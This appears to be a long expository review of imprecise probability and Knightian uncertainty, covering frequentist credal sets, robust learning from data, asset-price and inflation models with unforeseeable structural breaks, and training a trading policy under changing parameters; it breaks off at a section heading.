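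The blocks have to keep growing for the share of ones to keep swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. If the share is 1/3 after n entries, it cannot reach 2/3 before entry 2n, even if every new entry is a one. *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures* (Fierens and Fine, 2001) derives the general version of this limit and concludes that the waiting times between swings must grow at least exponentially. The block sequence swings as fast as possible, yet it completes only about ten swings between its thousandth and its millionth entry. A source can also change forever and still produce stable frequencies. If every block had 100 entries, for example, the share of ones would settle at 1/2.

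### Frequencies as lower and upper probabilities

A strict frequentist defines the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency, so a 1 in the block sequence has no probability. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, instead give it a lower probability of 1/3, the lowest value that its relative frequency keeps approaching, and an upper probability of 2/3, the highest. Their credal set contains every distribution that the observed frequencies approach again and again. A bet's lowest expected payoff over this set is the lowest value that its average payoff keeps approaching.

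This theory assumes that the sequence never ends, but nothing about how it arose. Fröhlich and colleagues also prove a converse. If there are finitely many outcomes, then for any credal set, some sequence has frequencies that produce the same lower and upper expectations. Any credal set an agent might hold over those outcomes therefore also describes some possible data.

But such a set need not involve any ambiguity. Someone who knows the rule behind the block sequence can predict every entry. Even someone who always guesses that the next entry will repeat the last makes only 19 mistakes in the first million. The range from 1/3 to 2/3 describes the running share but is a poor guide to the next entry.

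A finite sample also cannot establish the range. If the block sequence switched to alternating 0s and 1s after a million entries, its share of ones would converge to 1/2, and the lower and upper probabilities would both be 1/2. Fröhlich and colleagues accept this criticism but point out that finite data cannot establish convergence either. They treat convergence as an idealisation of frequencies that look stable, and divergence as one of frequencies that keep drifting over long periods. Researchers have observed such drift too. Fröhlich and colleagues think the theory will need assumptions about randomness before it has practical implications.

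### Sources that are imprecise at every trial

Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, attribute the imprecision to the source of the data. Their main model assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same lower and upper probabilities. They argue that such a model can represent a kind of indeterminacy that ordinary probability does not capture. Fierens and Fine likewise hold that no single member of their set of distributions is the true one.

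The same mathematics can describe an agent's beliefs about the refilled urns. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) explain in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* that each draw then has a definite chance, and that the set expresses the agent's uncertainty about that chance. They find it unclear how a source could generate data from a chance that is itself imprecise.

Walley and Fine estimate the lower probability by the smallest running share since a starting point that moves forward as the sample grows. If the starting point is the square root of the sample size, the estimate for the first million entries of the block sequence is the smallest running share between entries 1,000 and 1,000,000, which is exactly 1/3. The corresponding estimate of the upper probability is 0.667.

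This method fails when the swings are slower. Suppose each block ends at the cube of the position where the previous one ended, so that zeros fill entries 11 to 1,000 and ones fill entries 1,001 to one billion. At entry one billion, the method looks back only to about entry 31,600, where the share of ones was already 0.97. It therefore estimates the lower probability as about 0.97, although the true value is 0. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every choice of starting point, the estimate swings forever on some sequences.

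Walley and Fine's guarantee is correspondingly weak. As *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) restates it, the lower probability that the estimate is wrong by more than a given margin becomes negligible relative to the lower probability that it is right. But the lower probability that it is right does not approach one, because the model allows every trial to have the same intermediate chance, and the share would then settle at that value. The model implies that the share will end up between the lower and upper probabilities, but it does not determine whether the share will settle.

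### Looking along subsequences

In 2009, Pablo Fierens, Leandro Rêgo and Terrence Fine instead assumed that every trial has an ordinary probability, which may differ from trial to trial and depend on earlier outcomes. They looked for these differences in subsequences, such as the odd-numbered trials. If two coins with chances of heads of 1/3 and 2/3 alternate, the overall share of heads settles at 1/2, but the shares in the odd and even tosses settle at 1/3 and 2/3.

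Fröhlich and Williamson restate their main result for chances fixed in advance. Take n trials, k possible outcomes and a list of R rules for selecting trials. Consider only rules that have selected at least m trials. The probability that the observed share of some outcome under any of these rules differs by ε or more from the average chance of the selected trials is at most

2kR exp(−ε²m²/2n).

With 10,000 tosses and three rules (all tosses, odd tosses and even tosses), the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1 in 20,000. With a million rules, the bound on this probability exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. An agent that searches through enough subsequences will always find patterns, since some rule selects exactly the tosses that came up heads. It can therefore learn about variation in the source only if it has some idea of which subsequences to check.

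The variation along subsequences can matter more than the overall share. In another example from Fröhlich and Williamson, the same two coins take turns over ever longer stretches, so the overall share of heads swings between 4/9 and 1/2. Someone who set prices from this range would sell a ticket on heads for 1/2. An opponent who knew the pattern would buy only when the chance of heads was 2/3, gaining 1/6 per ticket on average.

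### A stable average from a changing source

Even when frequencies settle, the source may be changing in ways that no one can detect. Epstein and Schneider point out that in many processes the draws are independent and their probabilities change over time, yet the frequencies converge. No finite sample can distinguish a large class of these processes from an i.i.d. process, in which the draws are independent and all come from the same distribution. They cite a 1996 paper by Carsten Nielsen for a broad range of examples.

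A version of the refilled urns shows how this is possible. Suppose the coin ball is black. Before the first draw, someone tosses a fair coin for each urn and writes down how many of its other balls will be black, one for heads and three for tails. The administrators fill the urns from this list, so the chance of black is 0.4 in some urns and 0.8 in others. Given the list, the draws are independent but not identically distributed, and for almost every list the share of black converges to 0.6.

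To someone without the list, each draw is black with probability 0.6, independently of the others, exactly as if all the draws came from one urn with three black balls out of five. A test that wrongly rejects the fixed urn 5 percent of the time will also reject the changing urns 5 percent of the time, averaged over all the lists, no matter how many draws it uses. A suitable test could detect a particular list, such as one that alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, but the agent would have to think to look for it.

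The agent therefore cannot infer the chance of black in the next urn from a stable share of 0.6. If the agent knows that coin tosses produced the list, it can still use 0.6 as its probability for the next draw and faces no ambiguity. If it knows nothing about how the list was produced, its credal set runs from 0.4 to 0.8.

Knowing that the share of black draws will converge to 0.6 would not help much. Buying a ticket on black for 0.50 before every draw would earn an average of 0.10 per ticket in the long run, but convergence does not constrain the share in any finite stretch of draws. The next thousand urns could each have a 0.4 chance of black, and the buyer would then expect to lose 100.

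### Learning when draws are not identical

The agent learns nothing about such a sequence from ordinary updating. Each candidate process specifies the chance of every draw in advance, so past outcomes do not change its forecast for the next one. To learn, the agent must discard some of the candidates. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) studies when this benefits a maxmin agent. Cheng counts the agent as benefiting if the decision made with the data has at least as high an expected payoff, under the true process, as the decision made without them.

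In Cheng's main example, Netflix must decide how strongly to recommend a movie. Either every user likes it with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, in an unknown order. An aggressive recommendation yields 2 if the user likes the movie and −1 otherwise, while a mild one yields 1/2 or 0. In the worst case, where the probability is 1/3, the aggressive recommendation has an expected payoff of 0 and the mild one has 1/6, so without data Netflix chooses the mild one.

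Suppose the true probability that a user likes the movie is 1/3, and one in three users does like it. Under maximum likelihood, Netflix keeps only the processes that fit the data best. The true process gives each group of three users a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. A process in which the probability of liking the movie is 1 for the users who liked it and 3/5 for those who did not gives 1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25, which is higher. Netflix therefore discards the true process, recommends the movie aggressively and earns 0 on average instead of 1/6. Cheng notes that Epstein and Schneider's test has the same flaw. With α at 0.15, the test would discard the true process after 75 users, 25 of whom liked the movie.

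Cheng proposes keeping every process whose average probability over the observed users is close to the share of them who like the movie. By the law of large numbers, the true process is kept if the sample is large enough. If one in three users likes the movie, only the probability of 1/3 remains, and Netflix keeps the mild recommendation. If 80 percent like it, the next user's probability may still be either 3/5 or 1. Even at 3/5, the aggressive recommendation yields 0.8 and the mild one 0.3, so Netflix switches and gains.

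For the refilled urns, Cheng's method is more cautious than the α test, which makes the agent certain that the coin ball is black when 60 percent of the draws are black. If the coin ball is white and every urn so far held three other black balls, that agent puts the chance of drawing black from the next urn at 0.4 or more, when it could be as low as 0.2. Cheng's method treats both colours as possible as long as the share of black draws is between 0.4 and 0.6. Heyen's repairs to the α test also kept both colours at 60 percent, which is the safer conclusion even though it looked like a failure to learn.

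Cheng proves that keeping the true process is necessary for a guaranteed improvement. Keeping it is also sufficient if the decision problem is monotone, meaning that every option's payoff is a rescaled version of the same function, plus a constant. Netflix's problem is monotone because both recommendations do better when users like the movie.

In other problems, data can make the decision worse. Suppose Netflix must choose between two bets on the next user. Bet A pays 1 if the user dislikes the movie and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays 0.4 if the user likes it and −0.4 otherwise. Without data, the worst-case values are 0 for A and −0.13 for B, so a maxmin agent takes A. Once the data have ruled out a 1/3 probability that the user likes the movie, the worst-case values are 0 for A and 0.08 for B, so the agent takes B. If the probability is in fact 3/5, B is worth 0.08, while A would have been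 worth 0.4.

The agent still does better than the 0 that A guaranteed. Cheng shows that in every decision problem, if the true process survives, the new decision is worth at least as much as the old one's guaranteed value. This is weaker than improvement in every problem, which would require data that identify the true process uniquely. Such identification is generally impossible when future chances can differ from past ones.

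For finite samples, Cheng adapts confidence intervals for i.i.d. data so that the true process is retained with at least a chosen probability. Bewley (1988), in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, had already connected such intervals with credal sets. He argues that a classical confidence region can be viewed as a set of posterior means, one for each prior in a standardised set. A test of whether a parameter has a particular value then shows whether it is rational to act as if it has that value.

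Bewley interprets a confidence interval as expressing ambiguity about a parameter. When the parameter is an average, this ambiguity fades as data accumulate, but ambiguity about the next draw may not. If 60 percent of a million draws from the listed urns are black, a 95 percent interval for the average chance of black runs from about 0.599 to 0.601, but the chance in the next urn may still be 0.4 or 0.8.

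### Could one rich prior cover everything?

A Bayesian might object that none of this requires a credal set. A single prior could assign weight to the block sequence, the lists of urns and anything else the agent can imagine, and it would still give one probability for each draw.

The objection succeeds for sequences that follow a rule. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/1000 to the block sequence and the rest to a fair coin. Each entry that fits the block sequence doubles the odds on it, so after 20 entries the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. A prior can even give some weight to every sequence that a computer program could generate, because there are only countably many programs.

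No prior can give a positive probability to every list that follows no rule, because there are uncountably many of them. If a fair coin toss sets each chance in the list to 0.4 or 0.8, past draws also don't help predict the next chance. Any forecast between these values is then off by 0.2 on average, and any forecast outside them is off by more. For any prior, the long-run average error is therefore at least 0.2 on almost every list.

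An agent with the same information about every urn has no reason to care about the order of the draws. If it also has a single prior, de Finetti's theorem implies that it treats the draws as coming from a fixed source, so after enough of them it acts as if the chance on the next draw were known to be 0.6. A prior can avoid this only by treating some dates differently from others, as a prior with extra weight on the block sequence does. Epstein and Schneider consider such priors inapplicable when the agent has no information that distinguishes the dates. They add that Bayesian modellers can defend a specific prior only by its plausibility, and that in a complicated environment there may be no plausible prior.

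The Bayesian can reply that 0.6 is a fair price for someone who does not know the list, not an estimate of the chance in a particular urn. If coin tosses produced the list, an agent that refuses tickets at 0.50 gives up 0.10 per draw on average. This is a good reply if the agent has reason to think that the rest of the list will resemble the part already used. The credal set also rests on the assumption that every urn contains at least one non-coin ball of each colour. The prior needs that assumption and another about how often each composition will occur. Past draws cannot confirm the second assumption for urns that nobody has filled yet.

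## Economies with structural breaks that nobody can forecast

In the urn examples, the agent knew a rule that limited how much each urn could differ from the last. No one is given such a rule for an economy, so an economist who wants to model lasting ambiguity has to supply the limits. *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) does this for a stock market. It starts from Robert Lucas's 1978 model, in which one representative investor stands for the whole market and the share price is whatever makes that investor willing to hold all the shares. Dividends in Lucas's model follow one unchanging random process, but the 2021 paper allows structural breaks in that process.

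In their version, companies pay out a fixed share β of their earnings x as dividends, and earnings follow

log xₜ = ρ log xₜ₋₁ + μₜ + εₜ.

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of today's earnings level carries over to the next period. The term ε is a random shock with a known distribution. If the parameter μ stays constant, log earnings settle around μ/(1 − ρ). But μ occasionally jumps to a new value within a fixed interval, and no probability rule describes when it jumps or by how much.

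An econometrician can estimate the dates and sizes of past breaks, but could not predict the next one even from an infinite record. The ambiguity in the model therefore cannot be resolved, as with the refilled urns, and each possible value of μ gives a different likelihood.

The fixed interval has to be wide enough to include rare booms and busts. An investor who used all of it as a credal set and followed the maxmin rule would always act as if the worst possible value of μ were about to arrive and last forever. Frydman and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They assume the investor knows the current μ and let the investor use a narrower interval around it. The investor may, for example, feel confident that extreme breaks will not happen soon, and discounting makes the distant future matter less. The narrower interval must lie inside the wide one, but the model does not otherwise restrict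 it or explain how the investor chooses it. Data, market mood and popular stories about the economy may all influence the choice.

### Why the lower bound sets the price

A higher μ in any future period raises expected dividends from then on. The worst case is therefore that μ is at the bottom of the investor's interval in every future period, and the investor values the share as if that were certain. If utility is linear in consumption, the price is the sum of the dividends expected on this path, each discounted by a factor γ per period.

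Suppose companies pay out all their earnings, ρ is 0.5 and γ is 0.95 a year. Earnings are now 1 and μ is 0, so dividends will stay at 1 a year if nothing changes. This example ignores future random shocks to keep the arithmetic short. The wide interval for μ runs from −0.20 to 0.20, and the investor's own interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05. In the investor's worst case, log earnings fall to −0.05 next year and −0.075 the year after, eventually approaching −0.10. Dividends decline from 1 towards 0.905, and the share is worth 17.28.

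| μ in every future year | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| −0.20 (bottom of the wide interval) | 13.00 |
| −0.10 | 15.71 |
| −0.05 (bottom of the investor's interval) | 17.28 |
| 0 (no change) | 19.00 |
| 0.05 (top of the investor's interval) | 20.90 |
| 0.20 (top of the wide interval) | 27.84 |

An investor who was sure that μ would stay at 0 would pay 19.00, so ambiguity lowers the price by 1.72. The price depends only on the lower bound of the interval, so it would still be 17.28 if the investor raised the upper bound from 0.05 to 0.20.

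The price moves when earnings change and also when the investor revises the lower bound. Suppose a shock raises earnings by 10 percent. With the same interval the price rises only to 17.36, because about half of the gain disappears each year. If the investor also becomes gloomier and lowers the bound to −0.10, the price falls to 15.79, almost 9 percent below its starting point, even though earnings have improved. Frydman and colleagues regard this as their model's new prediction: the relationship between prices and earnings itself changes, at times and by amounts that nobody can foresee. (Their equation for market mood has a sign the wrong way round, so that optimism lowers the bound, but their text makes clear that optimism should raise it.)

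Under the unanimity rule with inertia, the model would not determine a price. An investor with the same interval who judged the share by its dividends alone would buy only below 17.28 and sell only above 20.90, so the present owners would keep their shares at every price in between. Larry Epstein and Tan Wang found a similar indeterminacy in a 1994 model with maxmin investors, when several distributions tied for the lowest expected utility. No such tie can occur here, because a lower μ is always worse.

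The figure of 17.28 also depends on the investor overlooking part of its own future behaviour. Suppose it always keeps the lower bound 0.05 below the current μ. If μ falls to −0.05 next year, which it considers possible, it will lower the bound to −0.10 and value the share at 15.67. Yet today's valuation assumes that the share will be worth 17.23 in that case. Frydman and colleagues argue that the investor cannot plan for such revisions because nobody can foresee them. This is a reasonable answer for changes of mood, but it is less convincing for a revision that follows directly from a fall in μ the investor has already allowed for.

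### Would rational investors learn the ambiguity away?

Frydman and colleagues claim that their kind of ambiguity is consistent with rational expectations and that the more common kind is not. Their argument rests on John Muth's 1961 proposal that an economist should describe people's expectations as the predictions of the economist's own model. Otherwise the model describes people who misunderstand the economy they live in and could do better by studying it. The rational expectations hypothesis applies this idea to models whose random processes never change. Such a model has a single correct forecast, and the hypothesis attributes that forecast to everyone.

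Suppose that μ is constant but unknown, and that an economist models investors as permanently ambiguous about it. Investors who understood the model would estimate μ from the record of earnings, and their ambiguity would fade as it does for a fixed urn. Frydman and colleagues conclude that lasting ambiguity about unchanging processes contradicts Muth's idea. But if μ is subject to unforeseeable breaks, no way of learning can remove the ambiguity, so investors who understand the model must remain ambiguous.

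The argument is sound for the very long run, but not within an investor's lifetime. If the random shocks to log earnings have a standard deviation of 0.2 a year and the investor knows ρ, a 95 percent confidence interval for a constant μ extends 0.392/√t on either side of the estimate after t years. This margin takes about 61 years to shrink to 0.05, which was enough to reduce the price from 19.00 to 17.28 in the example, and more than 1,500 years to shrink to 0.01. Muth's idea therefore rules out only ambiguity that the available data can resolve, and even in an unchanging economy an investor could reasonably face ambiguity about μ for a lifetime. The ambiguity may never fade if several models fit the data equally well, which Marinacci and Massari suspect is true of stock returns.

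Frydman and colleagues' own model also assumes a fixed interval for μ, which the data cannot establish. They say that past values of μ help an economist judge how wide the interval should be. But if the next break can be unlike any earlier one, it could take μ outside the range of past values. The fixed interval is a law about change, like the rule that every urn must contain a ball of each colour, except that here the economist has assumed it. An earlier version of the approach, in *The Knightian Uncertainty Hypothesis* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2019), needed the same kind of assumption for its bounds, which could move over time with the value of the parameter.

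Consistency is also a much weaker requirement in this model than under rational expectations, because any interval inside the wide one qualifies. The investor's interval need not contain the current μ. If μ stayed at 0 for fifty years, an investor with an interval from 0.05 to 0.10 would overestimate dividends every year and still be consistent with the model. Frydman and colleagues criticise behavioural finance, which explains prices partly by investors' psychology, for attributing this sort of systematic error to people. They can reply that nobody knew in advance that μ would stay at 0, but the longer it stays there, the harder it is to call the investor's refusal to adjust rational.

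### Confidence that follows a known rule

Frydman and colleagues know of only one earlier model that connects ambiguity with unforeseeable change. Cosmin Ilut and Martin Schneider presented it in a 2014 paper on business cycles, in which people face ambiguity about total factor productivity, the amount of output that a given quantity of labour and capital yields. A parameter that affects productivity changes over time in a way that no probability rule describes. The representative agent applies the maxmin rule to an interval of future values for this parameter, and the interval reflects the agent's confidence. When confidence falls, the lower bound falls too. The agent then acts as if it had learned that productivity will be lower, even if productivity has not changed.

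To solve the model, Ilut and Schneider also require that, in the long run, the average, variance and other sample moments of the changing parameter converge to those of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and constant variance. Frydman and colleagues object that productivity then eventually resembles an unchanging process, which rules out unforeseeable change in the long run.

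They accept that ambiguity about future productivity still cannot be resolved under this restriction. As with the listed urns, a stable long-run average does not determine the next value. However, the restriction fits poorly with the maxmin rule, because the agent's worst case has the parameter at its lower bound in every future period. If the bound stays below zero, the average along that path never converges to zero, so the restriction excludes the path on which the agent bases its choices. It still permits the same low values for any finite number of years, and discounting makes later values unimportant.

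Frydman and colleagues also object that changes in confidence are partly predictable in Ilut and Schneider's model. The bounds of the agent's interval follow a fixed autoregressive process, so they tend to return to a normal level at a known average rate. Suppose the same were true of the stock-market investor, whose lower bound is normally 0.05 below the current μ. If a loss of confidence increases this distance to 0.10, the price drops from 17.28 to 15.71. Someone who knew that half of the increase disappears each year on average could expect the price to recover, and could profit by buying. In Frydman and colleagues' model, nobody has grounds for expecting a recovery. In their 2019 paper, they make the related complaint that Ilut and Schneider's agents face ambiguity about the economy but the economist studying them does not.

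Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent limit the credal set differently. In their 2008 book *Robustness*, everyone shares one approximating model of the economy but trusts it to a different degree, and each person considers a set of models surrounding it. Frydman and Tabor (2022), in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, point out that Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that people with enough data could learn the correct model if it never changes. But that argument does not apply to the sets Hansen and Sargent have since considered, which include models whose parameters may vary over time in ways that the decision-maker cannot describe with probabilities. A model can therefore meet Frydman and colleagues' demand for lasting ambiguity by limiting how far the admissible models may depart from a shared approximation, instead of limiting change by a fixed interval for one parameter.

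### The Knight-Muth hypothesis and inflation

Frydman and Tabor apply the same ideas to inflation and call the result the Knight-Muth hypothesis. They use a standard equation, the New Keynesian Phillips curve, in which current inflation depends on an underlying level of inflation, the inflation people expect next period, and the output gap, which measures how far the economy is from its trend. The underlying level and the persistence of the output gap both undergo unforeseeable breaks within known intervals.

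Each possible path of these parameters implies one forecast of next period's inflation, and the model's prediction is the set of these forecasts. Frydman and Tabor assume that people hold one forecast from this set, which need not be the worst case. The ambiguity therefore affects the economist, who cannot tell which forecast people will hold or when they will change it. Frydman and Tabor add that one could combine their approach with the maxmin rule by giving people a range of forecasts.

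When the output gap is zero, inflation in this model equals

(1 − β) × actual underlying level + β × believed underlying level,

where β is now the weight on expected inflation. If β is 0.99, the actual level is 2 percent and people believe that it is 4 percent, inflation will be 3.98 percent. Their forecast of 4 percent is then almost exactly right because they hold it. Anyone trying to predict inflation in such an economy is mainly uncertain about what other people will come to believe. Frydman and Tabor limit this freedom with an anchoring constraint, which keeps the believed parameters within a certain distance of the current ones.

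In a 2025 paper, *Rational Expectations of Inflation Undergoing Unforeseeable Change*, Frydman and Tabor present a simpler version in which the breaks change the strength of the link between the output gap and inflation. People's forecasts depend on their beliefs about this strength. In the third part of *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Tabor explains that the model deliberately leaves these beliefs unexplained because nobody can objectively assess how strong the link will be after the next break.

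### Looking for breaks in the data

Frydman and Tabor's 2022 paper tests for breaks in US inflation, measured by the GDP price index, from the first quarter of 1969 to the first quarter of 2022 (213 quarters). Frydman and Tabor assume that each quarter's inflation equals ρ times the previous quarter's, plus a constant μ and a random shock. Keeping ρ and μ fixed over the whole period, they estimate ρ at 0.895 and long-run inflation at 3.6 percent. This equation fits badly, since its errors fail all four standard checks that they apply.

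They then use a search algorithm called Autometrics, which allows either parameter to shift in any quarter after the first. This creates 424 possible shifts, more than the number of observations, and the algorithm keeps those that are significant at the 0.5 percent level. About two would be kept by chance if there were no breaks and the equation were otherwise correct. The algorithm keeps 14, and the errors of the resulting equation pass all four checks.

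From 1975 to early 2020 the estimate of ρ stays at 0.525 and only μ shifts. The level around which inflation fluctuates is then μ/(1 − 0.525):

| Period | Estimate of μ | Level of inflation, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1975 to autumn 1976 | 2.33 | 4.9 |
| Late 1976 to end of 1979 | 3.63 | 7.6 |
| Early 1980 to early 1981 | 5.14 | 10.8 |
| Spring 1981 to end of 1982 | 2.44 | 5.1 |
| 1983 to 2006 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
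| Spring 2007 to early 2020 | 0.79 | 1.7 |

(The table leaves out the first quarter of 2007, when μ briefly jumped to 3.26.)

These estimates are good evidence that one fixed equation of this form does not describe US inflation. They are weaker evidence for Frydman and Tabor's claim that the breaks never lead back to an earlier state. Inflation fluctuated around 5 percent before the surge of the late 1970s and again just after it. The estimates of μ for these two periods differ by 0.11, and each has a standard error above 0.4. Some other regimes last only one quarter. The estimate of ρ for mid-2020 is −1.65, although the model requires a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm may be treating a few extreme observations as new regimes.

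Frydman and Tabor run the same search on the average forecast in the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters and find 19 shifts, again mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. Since 1991 the forecasts have fluctuated around 2.1 percent, close to the level of actual inflation. But the model implies that forecasts and inflation should be equally persistent, and this prediction fails. From 1988 on, estimated persistence is 0.833 for the forecasts and 0.525 for inflation through early 2020, a statistically significant difference. Frydman and Tabor suggest that forecasters may respond to factors that their simple model leaves out.

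### Do forecasters keep making the same errors?

A second group of tests examines forecast errors. If people have full information and rational expectations in an unchanging economy, their errors should average zero and be unpredictable from anything they knew at the time. Economists have long known that inflation forecasts fail this test. Victor Zarnowitz found in 1984 that roughly 70 percent of individual inflation forecasts were biased, compared with about 20 percent for output, and he thought structural change was part of the reason.

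Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) found that when forecasters revised their inflation forecasts upwards, inflation tended to turn out higher than the revised average forecast, so the average forecast underreacted to news. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact even though the average underreacts. They explain this with a model in which people exaggerate the importance of the news they receive. Both studies estimate a single relationship between forecast revisions and forecast errors for the whole period.

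In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) argue that the relationship is unstable. They derive predictions from five behavioural and three rational-expectations specifications and find that instability in individual forecasters' results contradicts all eight.

Frydman and Tabor reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using average forecasts from 1970 to 2021. Tabor reports the results in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*. For the 1970s, a revision of one percentage point predicts an error of 1.117 points in the same direction, with a standard error of 0.595. For 1980 to 2019, the figure is 0.072, with a standard error of 0.139. It is positive and significant for 2020 and 2021, but those years supply only eight observations. The gap between the first two estimates is about 1.7 times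 its standard error, slightly too small to be significant at the 5 percent level. The stronger evidence for a shift therefore comes from a separate search with Autometrics, which finds a significant positive relationship only from spring 1972 to early 1974.

In 2026 Joshua Stillwagon published another test, which applies the Bai-Perron method to the same survey from 1969 to 2016. The method divides a sample at the dates where separate equations fit the data best. Tabor (2026) summarises the results in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*. Once Stillwagon allows for breaks, the average forecast underreacts to news only after 1999. In earlier periods, forecast revisions do not significantly predict forecast errors, but the average error differs from zero and changes over time. The breaks coincide with changes in the leadership of the US Federal Reserve.

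Both tests reject a constant relationship, but they place the underreaction in different periods. Frydman and Tabor find it in the early 1970s and Stillwagon finds it after 1999, although both study forecasts from the same survey. Their samples end in different years and their methods differ, so neither set of dates is secure.

Stillwagon's results for individual forecasters are also less favourable to the Knight-Muth hypothesis than Tabor suggests. Individuals overreact in every period, though perhaps by different amounts, and the result is significant at the 1 percent level each time. One would expect this if people have a lasting tendency to exaggerate news.

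Eleonora Granziera, Pirkka Jalasjoki and Maritta Paloviita (2025) tested the European Central Bank's inflation projections for bias. They found none in the sample as a whole. They then allowed the bias to depend on current inflation and estimated the inflation rate at which it changes. When inflation is above 1.8 percent, the projections are too low by 0.10 to 0.37 percentage points, with the largest errors one to four quarters ahead. Mistaken assumptions about interest rates, exchange rates or oil prices do not explain this bias. The main sample excludes the financial crisis, the pandemic shock and the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, and the result also holds without any data after 2019.

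Tabor, who developed the Knight-Muth hypothesis with Frydman, counts this as evidence that forecast errors shift unforeseeably with the economy's structure. The finding does rule out a constant bias. But a bias that appears whenever inflation passes 1.8 percent follows a simple rule, and the bank could reduce it by raising its projections at those times. If anything, this is a change that forecasters could learn to anticipate.

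### What past breaks reveal about future ones

A break that surprised everyone may still have followed an undiscovered law. In the second part of *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Tabor concedes that breaks can be foreseeable even if they never repeat. Each new parameter value might come from one fixed probability distribution, which people could learn from past breaks and use to assign probabilities to future ones. Allan Timmermann proposed a stock-price model of this kind in 2001.

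Frydman and Tabor's estimates can illustrate such a law. The constant μ in their inflation equation shifts seven times in 212 quarters, and its eight values average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.65. If μ had a 3.3 percent chance of changing each quarter, and every new value came from a distribution with that average and standard deviation, the values would almost never repeat exactly, and an econometrician would find breaks in hindsight. A forecaster who knew the law would still face no ambiguity.

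This particular law does not fit very well, because it gives only about a 4 percent chance of going 95 quarters without a break, as happened between 1983 and the end of 2006. But someone who believes in a law can let the chance of a break vary too, perhaps by assuming that the economy switches at random between calm and turbulent periods.

 

Hajdini and Kurmann (2025), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, study random switching of this kind. They assume that inflation switches between recurring regimes by a known Markov rule and that people have full information and rational expectations. Even then, forecast errors can have a non-zero average and be predictable from earlier information. Predictable errors can therefore occur whether or not breaks follow a law.

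An apparent break may also come from an equation that is too simple. According to research that Tabor cites from an official evaluation of Sweden's central bank, 17.4 percent of an exchange rate change passes through to prices when inflation is high, and 6.9 percent when it is low. A forecaster who assumed one constant percentage would see a break whenever inflation moved from low to high, although the underlying relationship had not changed. Missing variables can have the same effect. Frydman and Stillwagon (2018) concede that additional variables might alter the breaks they found in investors' expectations.

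Seven shifts are too few to determine how often μ changes or what values it can take, and a law that fits them may fail at the eighth. The choice between a law and an interval therefore depends partly on judgment, and it can have large consequences.

Suppose inflation is 1.65 percent, ρ is 0.525 and μ is 0.79, roughly as in early 2020. Under the simple law above, expected inflation next quarter is 1.73 percent. Someone who accepts no law, but assumes μ will stay within the range of its past estimates, can say only that expected inflation is between 1.65 and 6.13 percent. Now consider a three-month loan, with all rates expressed per year. After inflation, the lender wants at least 1 percent and the borrower will pay at most 3 percent. If both accept the law, they can agree on any interest rate between 2.73 and 4.73 percent. If both use the interval and the maxmin rule, the lender plans for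 expected inflation of 6.13 percent and asks for at least 7.13 percent, while the borrower plans for 1.65 percent and offers at most 4.65 percent, so they make no loan.

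## A trading policy trained never to become certain

The borrower and the lender could agree on an interest rate once both accepted a law for how inflation changes. Anyone who trains a trading policy by simulation has to adopt a similar law for prices, because the simulator needs one to produce a price path. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) study which laws leave a policy prepared for change. Their policy is a neural network that takes the prices seen so far and outputs the next trade. They train it until it performs well over many simulated paths.

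Past data give only rough estimates of some simulator parameters, such as a stock's volatility (the typical size of its price moves). A policy trained as if the best estimate were exact may do badly when that estimate is wrong. A common remedy, which roboticists call domain randomization, is to draw the parameter at random for each simulated path and hide it from the policy. At the start of a path, the policy then needs trades that work for many possible values.

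But the drawn value stays fixed for the rest of the path, so the policy can infer it from prices, and its uncertainty fades as it does for a fixed urn. Training therefore teaches the policy to rely increasingly on its estimate as a path goes on. If volatility changes in the real market after the policy has settled on a value, it is slow to detect the change. Mueller and colleagues instead let the hidden parameter change during each path, so that the policy never becomes certain of it.

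### How uncertainty settles at a positive level

A simpler example shows why a moving parameter prevents certainty. Suppose an agent starts with a normal prior of variance 1 for some parameter, and each period observes the parameter plus random noise of variance 1. If the parameter is fixed, every observation adds 1 to the reciprocal of the posterior variance, so after t observations the variance is 1/(1 + t), or roughly 1/t.

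Now suppose that the parameter takes a random step of variance 0.1 before each observation. If the posterior variance was P, the step raises it to P + 0.1, and the next observation lowers it to (P + 0.1)/(P + 1.1). The variance settles where these two effects cancel:

P = (P + 0.1)/(P + 1.1), or P² + 0.1P − 0.1 = 0.

The positive solution is P = (−0.1 + √0.41)/2, or about 0.27.

| Observations | Posterior variance, fixed parameter | Posterior variance, moving parameter |
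|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.270 |

Once the variance has settled, the agent moves its estimate 27 percent of the way towards each new observation, so all observations before the last ten have a combined weight of only 4 percent. An agent that believes the parameter is fixed weights all observations equally, so each new one moves its estimate less than the previous one did.

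Suppose both agents estimate the parameter to be 0 after 100 observations, and it then jumps to 2. Ten observations later, the agent that allows for movement has an average estimate of 1.91. The other agent's average estimate is 0.18, about 19 of its posterior standard deviations below the true value.

### The same spread of beliefs at every date

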